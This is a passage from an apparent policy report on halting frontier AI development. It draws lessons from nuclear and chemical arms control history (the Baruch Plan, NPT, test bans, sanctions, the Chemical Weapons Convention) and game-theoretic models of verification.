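The Soviet Union would therefore have had to admit foreign surveyors and give up its own bomb programme while the United States was still armed. It would also have had to trust Washington to agree later that the controls were good enough. Even then, American scientists would have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists might not have.

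Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and only then consider how to enforce the ban. He also insisted on keeping the veto. His plan would have required the United States to give up its atomic weapons in return for a promise, while American soldiers were going home from Europe and Soviet troops were still there.

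The UN commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune). The vote achieved nothing, because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's cables, describes a Soviet government that wanted to look reasonable but did not necessarily want a deal. In November 1946, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but only within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Decades later, Gromyko concluded that Stalin would never have given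 up the bomb and knew that Truman would not either.

The Americans didn't offer other terms. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the plan as a whole. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The allied bloc's strategy for AI has the same weakness. When Baruch made his offer, the United States had the largest lead any country has had in nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union decided to catch up, as the laggard does in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

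### Atoms for Peace

By 1953, both countries had large weapons programmes, and the United States tried a much smaller proposal. In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) suggested that the leading nuclear governments give some of their uranium and bomb material to an international agency, which would make it available for peaceful uses such as generating electricity. The proposal did not require either side to disarm first, and it offered other countries civil nuclear technology as an inducement.

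Eisenhower also hoped that the agency would slow the arms race. Fischer explains in *Looking back* that it was supposed to draw down American and Soviet stocks until neither country had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. By the time the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, none of Eisenhower's four main aims, including this one, was likely to be achieved soon.

The Soviet government was sceptical and wanted a ban on using nuclear weapons before it discussed anything else. It dropped that condition in 1954, when Washington was preparing to set up the agency without Soviet participation. Moscow did not want the United States to dominate civil nuclear power worldwide, and it saw a chance to gain political influence and scientific contacts. A great power can join a body it distrusts because it doesn't want its rival to run the body alone. This motive was not enough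 for AI in 2026, when the United States and China each stayed out of bodies the other had helped to found, but in 1954 many countries wanted civil nuclear power and only a few could supply it.

Getting broad membership meant accepting weak inspection. India and other developing countries objected to controls that would apply to them and not to the nuclear powers, and the Soviet Union supported them. Under the agency's founding statute, inspectors could check only material and equipment that the agency had supplied or that governments had chosen to submit. A country could legally build another plant beside an inspected one and keep inspectors out of it. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *IAEA and International Safeguards* gives the example of India, which had some plants under inspection but made the plutonium for its 1974 test in others.

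Sharing technology also carried a risk. According to a Toynbee Prize Foundation review (2024) of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, countries that received nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons. Some of them may have sought the assistance because they already wanted a bomb, so this doesn't prove that the assistance caused the weapons programmes. But the assistance did train people and supply equipment that a weapons programme could use.

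Supporters of open AI bodies can still take some encouragement from the IAEA, which began weak and became stronger, though only after the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it to. American officials had thought of its inspections as a stopgap until a disarmament agreement. When governments needed someone to check compliance with the NPT, the agency already had trained inspectors. The NPT then required non-nuclear members to put all their nuclear material under inspection.

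### What the superpowers wanted from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

West Germany was the main obstacle. Germany had invaded Russia twice within living memory, and the Soviet government was determined to keep it from getting the bomb. But the United States had stationed nuclear weapons in allied countries, including West Germany, for those countries' forces to use if the Soviet Union invaded. It was also planning a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several members of NATO, its alliance with Western Europe and Canada. The United States hoped the fleet would reassure its allies, but the Soviet government saw it as a way of giving West Germany access to nuclear weapons.

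China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made the United States and the Soviet Union more willing to compromise. American officials had warned that a test would put pressure on other countries to build their own bombs, for safety or prestige. With more nuclear states, more governments could start a war that the superpowers could not control.

*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) traces how the United States and the Soviet Union settled the German question between 1964 and 1966. The United States gave up the NATO fleet. The Soviet Union stopped objecting to American weapons on allied territory, provided that Americans kept custody of them. They wrote this understanding into a draft of the treaty's first article, which barely changed before the 1968 signing. The wording did not openly permit the existing arrangements, but it did not forbid them.

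McDonnell argues that the deal worked because neither side gained an advantage, both were thinking about a danger years away, and cheating would have been obvious. Nobody could secretly build a multinational fleet. These conditions come from a study of only three Cold War negotiations, so they are better used as a checklist than as a general rule. They still fit this deal well, since the United States lost little military strength by cancelling the fleet and the Soviet Union kept everything it had.

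### What everyone else received

The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to inspections. In return, the treaty promises them access to civil nuclear technology and negotiations "in good faith" on nuclear disarmament.

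For many governments, the biggest benefit of the treaty was that their neighbours would also promise not to build nuclear weapons. It helped solve a coordination problem for countries that were willing to live without the bomb as long as their rivals did too. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* describes a separate arrangement for American allies, in which the United States protected them with its nuclear weapons while they renounced nuclear weapons of their own.

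The disarmament promise has disappointed most of the countries that accepted it. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a different treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely. It took effect in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. This suggests that the great powers can ignore a large majority of the world's governments if they face no penalty for staying out. Because the ban has no such penalty, it is not a fair test of a coalition that would cut off trade with outsiders.

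### Was the treaty collusion?

Scholars had usually described the NPT either as a grand bargain, in which non-nuclear states accepted limits in return for benefits, or as a cartel that the nuclear powers forced on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combined the two views in a game-theoretic model. In the model, a few states want the bomb whatever others do, and only the superpowers acting together can stop them. But it is impractical for the superpowers to coerce every state, so the regime works only if most join willingly. These states must expect the superpowers to restrain the few, because otherwise they would be giving up the bomb while a neighbour built one.

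In a book roundtable (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Coe explained why the superpowers had to work together. Each might have liked only its own allies to have the bomb. But if the United States let its allies get nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would let its own do the same. Neither would gain much over the other, and both would lose influence over allies that no longer needed their protection. The table illustrates the argument with invented numbers, with the American result first.

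| | Soviet Union restrains its allies | Soviet Union lets its allies arm |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains its allies | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| United States lets its allies arm | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the superpowers faced it year after year. A country that lets its allies arm gains 1 until its rival responds, then loses 2 every year. As long as both governments care about the future, they do better by restraining their allies.

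Retaliation would have come in time because an ally needs years to build a useful arsenal, and one more British or Polish bomb would not have decided the Cold War. It would be a weaker threat under an AI halt because a country could secretly build a lead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Coe and Vaynman support their argument with records of the treaty negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They found that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed every state it suspected of wanting nuclear weapons, including its friends, in getting them. More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. That is consistent with an effective regime, although some of the others would have given up because of the expense or because they felt safe.

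Critics accept that the superpowers colluded but dispute why. Coe and Vaynman stress trouble within the alliances, where France had become a difficult ally after getting the bomb and China had broken with Moscow. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that the real cause was the growing Soviet ability to strike the United States. In his view, once each superpower could destroy the other, both wanted stability in Europe and, above all, to prevent a German bomb.

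Soviet behaviour towards India supports Nuti's argument. During the treaty negotiations, a Soviet diplomat said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, while a West German one could lead to a third world war. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 test. The United States reached quiet understandings with Israel, Pakistan and South Africa when it could not stop their programmes. Both superpowers worked hardest against proliferation when doing so did not conflict with their other interests.

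Nicholas Miller, whose book was the subject of the 2019 roundtable, puts more weight on China's test and the fear that other countries would follow. Coe replies that President Kennedy's government had already begun to discourage allies from acquiring nuclear weapons in 1961, after France's test and before China's. The timing favours a gradual change that China's test sped up. The dispute matters for AI because the explanations imply different triggers for cooperation between rivals. If Nuti is right, the United States and China are more likely to cooperate when each feels vulnerable to the other's AI than when one has a comfortable lead.

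### Why China and France stayed out until 1992

The treaty took effect in 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. China and France did not join for another 22 years, though both could have joined as recognised nuclear powers and kept their weapons.

China denounced the treaty as a scheme to preserve an American and Soviet monopoly. It had some reason for suspicion, because in 1963 American officials had sounded out Moscow about stopping the Chinese bomb programme. France had built its bomb to avoid depending on Washington, and it stayed outside the treaty because it did not want to endorse rules that the superpowers had written. But it announced in 1968 that it would behave as if it had signed. China accepted no such limits and reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s.

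France announced in June 1991 that it would join, and China followed in August. Each had several possible motives.

| Motive | France | China |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | It was the only member of the European Community outside the treaty. | It was trying to end its isolation after the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, and France's decision left it as the only recognised nuclear power outside. |
| Security | The Cold War was over, and the treaty helped to keep a reunited Germany and states such as Iraq from getting the bomb. | The Soviet threat had faded, and the treaty restrained Japan and other neighbours. |
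| Economics | It already followed most of the export rules, so joining changed little for its nuclear industry. | It wanted foreign reactors, technology and aid, and Japan had just begun to consider weapons policy when it gave aid. |

Reputation best explains the timing of China's decision to join the treaty. China announced it two months after France, during a visit by Japan's prime minister, the first leader of a major industrial democracy to come since the Tiananmen killings. But Japan was also a large aid donor, so the visit fits the economic explanation too. Security explains why the old objections had lost their force better than it explains the timing. For France, the economic motive looks weak. Both countries also had a procedural reason to hurry, because only members could vote in 1995 on whether to extend the treaty.

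These motives could all work because joining required little of either country. Neither had to give up any warheads. China had to require inspections on its nuclear exports, a real change but a small one compared with disarming. The two accessions are therefore good evidence that isolation can move a great power when little is at stake, but they give little reason to think it would make one stop building frontier AI.

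### When the limits applied to the superpowers

Agreements that restricted the superpowers' own weapons were harder to achieve. In March 1958, the Soviet Union proposed that the nuclear powers stop testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. Testing stopped that November, although President Eisenhower had to overlook one late Soviet test, and the moratorium lasted nearly three years. New American data suggested that a country could hide tests more easily than scientists had thought, so the United States asked for many more inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. After a hostile summit in Vienna in June 1961, each side began preparing to blame the other. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, and the United States did so two weeks later.

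McDonnell finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union proposed a halt to testing, since a halt would have preserved the American lead. The offer shows that a country that is behind will sometimes propose a freeze. The collapse is more discouraging, because each government's growing doubt about the other was enough to cause it, even without a change in either's view of testing.

Governments agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never taken effect. The treaty names 44 countries with nuclear reactors or research facilities, and all of them must ratify it before it can take effect. Britain, China and Russia wanted this rule so that they would not give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India objected to being named and refused to sign.

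At the end of 2025, the treaty still needed ratification from nine of the 44. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, and the US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. More than 170 countries had ratified, but any one of the nine could keep the treaty from taking effect. China signed on the first day and may be waiting for the United States to ratify, which gives each of them an excuse not to.

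Naming so many states is risky. If each of the 44 had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all would ratify would be about 10%. With five named states, it would be 77%. The NPT avoided this problem by naming only the three governments that were already promoting it, so China and France could stay out without blocking the treaty.

The treaty has been of some use even though it is unratified. Between its adoption and the end of 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear tests. The major powers had already tested enough to trust their weapons and could study them with computers, so they gave up much less by ending tests than a country would by stopping AI development.

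An agreement to halt frontier AI would have to name the United States and China, because neither would stop alone. It might also name the main chip-producing countries that can sign treaties. Naming every country with a large data centre would give many more countries a veto and add little safety, since members could apply the export controls to non-members.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

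The NPT is a better model for stopping other countries from catching up with the United States and China than for stopping the two leaders. In the race table at the start of this report, the two countries each get 2 if both race and 6 if both hold back. Suppose extra competitors would make a race more dangerous and cut that 2 to 1. An AI version of the NPT could bring the result back to 2 by keeping those competitors out, but only a halt that binds the leaders would raise it to 6.

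Such a treaty would be much easier to negotiate. Both governments could keep their best systems, and few other countries could build equivalent ones, so there would be few states to coerce. The supply chain would also help, since Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each item on the main international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59. But the treaty would not necessarily stop the United States and China from racing each other while they kept dangerous AI from others, just as the superpowers agreed on the NPT while their own arsenals were growing.

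The offer of civil technology would also be harder to copy for AI. A power station's fuel needs further processing before anyone can use it in a bomb, and inspectors can look for the plants that do this processing. But the same AI chips can run a hospital's software one week and train a more dangerous model the next. A coalition could share only existing models, through data centres it controlled, but poorer countries would then depend on it in the way India feared in the 1950s.

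China may not cooperate with the United States on AI as the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. Macdonald asked in 2017 whether a rising China would want to collude with the United States as Moscow had. The Quincy Institute argues that competition among the United States, Russia and China is now eroding the cooperation that the nuclear regime depended on. China would gain more from an AI cartel, and risk less, if it joined as an equal rather than as the weaker partner.

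The Baruch Plan is the more obvious precedent for a halt, but the two sides' positions are different now. In 1946, one country had the bomb and the other didn't, so any order of steps would have left one of them exposed. The United States and China both have advanced AI, and neither has superintelligence to dismantle. They could stop on the same day, as the United States and the Soviet Union more or less did with nuclear testing in 1958.

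The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1987, when they agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty held until 2019, partly because each side still had thousands of other nuclear weapons to protect itself. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues offers something similar, since the United States and China would keep most of their chips and could continue using their existing models. But it forbids the AI systems that each government expects to matter most, whereas the missiles were only one part of each side's arsenal.

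## What economic pressure did to membership of nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

Once the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that no other country should get nuclear weapons, they had to make other governments accept this. Washington often did so by threatening to cut off aid, loans or trade. Such threats stopped some weapons programmes and helped bring at least one government into the NPT. They had much less effect on countries that could manage without American help.

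### Why successful threats leave little evidence

The policy looks like a failure when judged only by the sanctions Washington actually imposed. Once a country had started a weapons programme, sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases (14%). Matthew Fuhrmann cites this figure in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, drawing on Nicholas Miller's 2018 book on American non-proliferation policy.

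Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that such counts miss most of the policy's effect. They suffer from a selection effect, because they leave out governments that the threat of sanctions deterred. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb, and the threat persuades 14 of them not to start. The other six go ahead because they want the bomb badly or have little to lose, and sanctions then stop only one. Washington's sanctions would have worked in one of the six cases where it imposed them, but the policy as a whole would have stopped 15 of the 20 governments.

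It is hard to distinguish governments deterred by the threat of sanctions from those that never wanted a bomb. To separate the two, Miller used a change in American law. From 1976, Congress required presidents to cut aid to countries that traded in certain equipment for making bomb material, unless the president granted a waiver. If the threat mattered, countries that relied on the United States for trade, aid or protection should have become less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes after the change, compared with countries that did not rely on it.

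Miller found this pattern in data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since. Miller's dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), credits the threat of sanctions with much of that decline.

Other things besides the threat changed in the 1970s. Julia Macdonald points out in the roundtable that the main nuclear exporters began to coordinate their restrictions at about the same time, which made a bomb harder to build regardless of what Washington threatened. The NPT was also gaining members. Miller's results hold up when the analysis accounts for NPT membership, but Fuhrmann suspects that the treaty may still explain part of the change. Many of the dependent countries also had American military protection,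 so they had less need for a bomb.

The finding is about weapons programmes, and a government can have such a programme while belonging to the treaty. The individual cases are more useful for judging how pressure affects membership.

### Taiwan and South Korea

South Korea signed the NPT in 1968 and began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops. It ratified the treaty in April 1975, while the United States and Canada were using reactor sales to pressure it. The United States then threatened to withhold finance for a nuclear power station, and to reconsider the whole relationship, unless South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

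Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970, but its scientists were working towards a bomb. In 1976, American officials found signs that it was preparing to extract plutonium, and made it promise to stop and close the laboratory. Taiwan later resumed some of the work. In 1988, after one of its senior nuclear scientists, who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States, Washington made Taiwan shut its main research reactor for good.

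Miller explains why sanctions could stop the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes when they failed against most others. Both governments had started before the new American laws and so underestimated the risk of punishment, and both depended on the United States for their defence. The pressure brought South Korea into the treaty. Taiwan was already a member, but it still had to be caught twice before it stopped its programme.

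Threatening to stop defending an ally is risky. Washington's threat to South Korea worked partly because Washington never had to carry it out. If it had, South Korea would have been left to defend itself and would have had a much better reason to build a bomb.

Sharing civilian technology can create the same kind of dependence. Miller (2017), in *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. The programmes gave them more skill but also exposed them to foreign intelligence and pressure. This is somewhat reassuring for a coalition that wants to share AI with its members, as long as it can cut off their access. It could cut off access to AI that runs in its own data centres, but not to a model that members have already copied.

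### Pakistan and India

Pakistan never joined the NPT, and American pressure on it depended on whether Washington needed its help. The United States cut off most aid in April 1979 because of Pakistan's uranium enrichment. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and by 1981 Washington was offering $3.2 billion over six years for Pakistan's support against the Soviet army. The United States cut aid again in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the United States lifted most of the remaining sanctions after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it again needed Pakistan's help.

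Miller's book treats Pakistan as evidence that rewards work less well than sanctions. Andrew Coe disagrees in the roundtable, arguing that a reward for giving up the bomb has to depend on giving it up, and Pakistan expected American help either way. Coe's explanation fits the dates better, so the case is weak evidence of what a reliable reward could have achieved.

India had an even stronger position. After it tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporters restricted sales of nuclear technology. After it tested weapons in 1998, the United States cut aid and opposed many international loans to the country. Neither response made India join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 2005, the United States wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China, and President Bush offered it civil nuclear trade.

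The main exporters coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines normally required a buyer to put all its nuclear facilities under inspection. The group had to agree to an exception for India, and all 45 members did so in September 2008. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT, but it promised to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors, tighten its export controls and continue its halt to testing.

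The exemption gave India one of the main benefits of membership without its main duty. Supporters could fairly say that 34 years of pressure had not brought India in, and that partial inspection was better than none. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it, so the lesson for other governments was that holding out works for a country the members want as a friend. A coalition that exempts India from AI trade penalties for the same reason should expect other large outsiders to ask for the same terms.

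### North Korea left, and Iran has stayed

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 under pressure from its patron, the Soviet Union, which promised it nuclear power reactors in return. But North Korea delayed inspections until 1992, and the Soviet Union collapsed before delivering the reactors. When inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice in June 1993, one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect.

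The 1994 Agreed Framework froze North Korea's plutonium programme in return for fuel oil, two reactors and an easing of sanctions. Miller writes in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that the United States repeatedly delayed these benefits and that North Korea secretly began enriching uranium. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Economic pressure, the failure of the deal and the discovery of the enrichment programme all came before the withdrawal, and it is hard to say which mattered most.

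Miller concludes from this and three other cases that a government has little reason to give in to a threat of sanctions if it expects to be punished either way. Such a threat is also a promise not to impose sanctions, or to lift them, if the target complies. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under sanctions. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003, and eight years later NATO helped to overthrow its government. In 2018 the United States left its nuclear deal with Iran and restored sanctions although Iran was complying.

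Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970, and neither sanctions nor two wars had made it leave by late November 2026. Its compliance, however, is in question. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which is close to weapons grade. In the quarter before the agency's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

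A second war began on 28 February 2026. The two sides signed a 14-point memorandum in June, and the agency expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But the 60 days they had set aside to negotiate a final agreement ended in August without one.

Since then, Iranian politicians have used the threat of leaving to bargain. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that the decision would depend on how Washington behaved (Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026)). The next day, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that lawmakers had submitted a withdrawal bill. On 23 November, the foreign ministry said that Iran was still a member and had not decided to leave, while the Russian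 news agency Sputnik noted that parliament was still considering withdrawal.

Iranian lawmaker Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani said that senior officials had directed that Iran would not leave the treaty, according to the Egyptian newspaper Veto. He thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a weapon, and warned that even debating withdrawal in parliament could harm Iran further. On this view, Iran stays because leaving would be dangerous, and the treaty keeps a member that ignores important duties.

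That is still useful to the other members. When the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran at a UN Security Council meeting in October to let inspectors in, he could call access "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)), which he could not say of access to India's military reactors. But the bombing has done more than sanctions to end inspection. This is a warning for the AI agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, which relies on both inspectors and the threat of military strikes.

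### China's promise on missile exports

The United States has rarely put economic pressure on a country that was already a nuclear power, but it did so over China's missile sales. In June 1991, the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese state companies for supplying Pakistan with technology for the M-11, a short-range missile. It also blocked some sales of satellite equipment and fast computers to China.

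The sanctions seemed to work quickly. In November, China told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that it would follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime if Washington lifted the sanctions. The regime is an informal group of exporting countries that restricts sales of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China confirmed the promise in writing in February 1992, and the sanctions ended in March.

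Then the two governments disagreed about what China had promised. China said the M-11 fell outside the limits because of its short range, while the United States argued that it could fly far enough with a lighter load. Washington imposed new sanctions in August 1993 over further shipments to Pakistan. The sanctions also hurt American satellite makers, which used Chinese rockets and lobbied for relief. In October 1994, China agreed to stop exporting missiles inherently able to exceed the limits, and the United States again lifted its sanctions. China applied to join the group in 2004, but the members have not admitted it.

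The pressure produced promises and probably some restraint, but not membership. Sanctions may not have been the only reason for the first promise. In 1991 Congress was also threatening to raise tariffs on all Chinese goods, and China was trying to end its isolation after Tiananmen. That effort also helps explain why China joined the NPT in March 1992.

China also had less to lose by agreeing, and less ability to retaliate, than it would have over AI. Missile exports earned it money and influence, but it could give up some of them without weakening its own forces. In 1991, its economy was about 6% the size of America's at market exchange rates. By 2025 it was about two-thirds the size, and China controlled minerals that American factories needed. The 1991 case is better evidence about a poor country that wanted trade and technology than about the China that an AI coalition would face.

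### The chemical weapons treaty's trade rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Its rules on trade with non-members depend on how useful a chemical is to ordinary industry.

| Type of chemical | Example | Rule for trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and ingredients with few other uses | Sarin, a nerve agent | Ban from April 1997 |
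| Schedule 2: ingredients with some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | Ban from April 2000 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | Exports allowed if the buyer's government certifies peaceful use |

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the Senate delayed its approval for four years. The treaty could take effect without the United States, 180 days after any 65 countries had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, which set the date at 29 April 1997. American chemical companies now knew when the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members would start, and that they would apply to the United States if the Senate did nothing.

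The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby, warned that staying out of the treaty could put as much as $600 million a year in sales at risk. It supported the treaty even though its members would have to accept inspections. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than needed. The United States and China both ratified it the next day, and Russia followed in November.

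The companies' fear probably won the treaty some votes among Republican senators, who were divided over it. But $600 million was only about 1% of American chemical exports, so the money alone can't explain the result. American law already required the army to destroy its chemical weapons stockpile, so the treaty took little away from the military. President Clinton also accepted 28 conditions from the Senate and promised to consider withdrawing if the treaty helped to spread chemical weapons.

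Still, the design deserves some credit. The penalty was a rule that American negotiators had helped to write, and it would begin automatically. Other governments did not have to decide individually to punish the United States, so Washington had no obvious country to retaliate against. The treaty would enter into force once enough countries had ratified it, which set a deadline without giving any great power a veto. An AI agreement could copy both features, restricting chips first and AI services a few years later, although frontier AI matters far more to Washington than nerve gas did in 1997.

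The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules have not persuaded every government to join. Egypt and North Korea have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Syria stayed out for 16 years after the treaty took effect and joined in 2013 only when the United States was threatening air strikes. Investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. Like Iran, Syria was much more willing to accept membership under threat than to comply.

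### Whether an international body can prevent retaliation

A coalition that penalises a great power may suffer less retaliation if an international organisation supports it. In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Mertens studied sanctions from 1945 to 2005 and checked whether the target imposed its own within a year. An organisation's support can reduce retaliation by holding the coalition together, suggesting that more countries may join if the target hits back, and making retaliation look less justified.

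Weak countries may impose sanctions only when they do not expect retaliation, which would make their risk of facing it look too low. Mertens therefore used a two-stage model, which first estimates whether a government carries out its threat of sanctions and then whether the target retaliates.

| Size of the sanctioning side's economy | Risk of retaliation without an organisation's support | Risk with support |
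|---|---|---|
| More than 100 times the target's | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Less than a third of the target's | 12.2% | 1.7% |

The middle-power coalition would fall between these rows, because the rich democracies and India together have a larger economy than either great power but a smaller one than both combined. The coefficients in Mertens's simplest model imply a risk of about 8% for two sides of equal size, falling to about 1% with an organisation's support.

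Those figures are almost certainly too low for AI. Most of the disputes in the data were about much smaller matters, and the main sample contains only 73 cases of retaliation. Organisations may also prefer to support sanctions that are unlikely to provoke retaliation. Mertens tried to correct for this, and support still seemed to protect weaker countries. But when a test followed the same pairs of countries over time, the average effect of support was no longer statistically significant. The extra benefit for weaker countries remained.

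The United States is the target in two of Mertens's examples. In 1973, Arab oil exporters coordinated an embargo through their own organisation, and Washington responded with diplomacy and domestic energy measures instead of sanctions. In 2015, the World Trade Organization authorised Canada and Mexico to impose more than $1 billion in trade penalties on the United States over its meat-labelling rules. The United States did not retaliate, although its economy was almost seven times as large as theirs combined. Congress repealed the rules before the penalties began, so the second case shows that a threat worked, not that a great power tolerated sanctions. The threat also depended on a court-like process that Washington accepted then and has since weakened by blocking appointments to the appeals body.

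An AI coalition could not get the UN Security Council's support, because the United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions. It might instead seek support from a new treaty organisation or a group of regional ones. Mertens found the protective effect for 11 of 14 organisations examined separately, including some that were far from neutral, such as the oil exporters' group OPEC. A coalition should therefore seek an organisation's support but still prepare for retaliation.

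### Dependent states and great powers

The nuclear record is fairly encouraging about the use of economic pressure on countries that rely on those applying it. A threat can stop these countries if it comes early, they believe it, and they expect relief when they comply. The United States and China together could probably deter most other countries from starting a superintelligence programme, because a government that lost access to both would have few other suppliers of chips or AI services. This supports the enforcement side of Scher and colleagues' plan.

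Economic pressure offers much less to a coalition that wants to stop the great powers. China and the United States already have large AI industries, so the better comparison is with weapons programmes that had already started, where sanctions rarely worked. The two great powers that responded to economic pressure gave up little, and nothing they considered central to their security: China limited some missile sales, and the United States accepted a ban on weapons it was already destroying. Current chip controls are a different kind of pressure, because they were designed to slow China down rather than to bring it into an agreement.

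Researchers could gather better evidence by starting with threats instead of sanctions. They could list every case in which governments threatened a country over joining or leaving an arms control treaty, including cases where it gave in immediately. They would then need to record how much the country depended on those threatening it, how badly it could hurt them in return, and how much it valued the forbidden weapon. The middle-power plan would look much stronger if countries that could retaliate joined as often as dependent countries that valued the weapon equally.

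The chemical weapons treaty offers a more precise test, because its second trade ban began on a date known in advance. If the ban persuaded governments to join, countries that traded heavily in Schedule 2 chemicals should have hurried to do so before April 2000, while otherwise similar countries that traded little in them should not have. For great powers, the best evidence would be Chinese records from 1991 showing whether leaders discussed the sanctions when deciding to make the missile promise, or mainly wanted to end their isolation.

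## Can rivals verify each other's compliance on AI?

Economic pressure is unlikely to force the United States or China to stop building frontier AI, but each might stop by choice if it could see that the other had stopped too. Verification therefore affects whether states join an agreement as well as whether they comply with it.

Verification can also keep states out of an agreement. An inspector who checks a data centre might learn how its owner trains AI models, or how best to attack the building. A government may therefore refuse to sign because its rival would learn too much, or because it can't check whether its rival is complying.

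### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this dilemma is the main reason rivals seldom limit their weapons, even though both would save money by doing so. In their model, one state might arm secretly and another monitors it. A deal has to satisfy two requirements:

- **Transparency:** monitoring must catch cheating often enough that cheating doesn't pay.
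- **Security:** monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned.

A simplified example uses the version of the AI race with a shared harm of 1, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 6 if both show restraint and 5 if both race. A state that cheats gets 7 if nobody notices, and 5 if its rival catches it and starts racing.

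Inspections also reveal secrets, which make a race more attractive to the inspecting state. Suppose inspections thorough enough to catch every violation would add 1 to the value of racing if the site held few secrets, and 3 if it held many. Less thorough inspections reveal proportionally less.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Value of cheating | Value of breaking the deal to race, few secrets | Value of breaking the deal to race, many secrets |
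|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.4 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| 60% | 5.8 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 5.2 | 5.9 | 7.7 |

The deal lasts only if cheating and breaking the deal are both worth less than 6. If the site holds few secrets, inspections that catch 60% or 90% of cheats are enough. If it holds many, no detection rate works. Deterring cheating takes at least a 50% chance of detection, but the inspecting state prefers to race once that chance passes a third.

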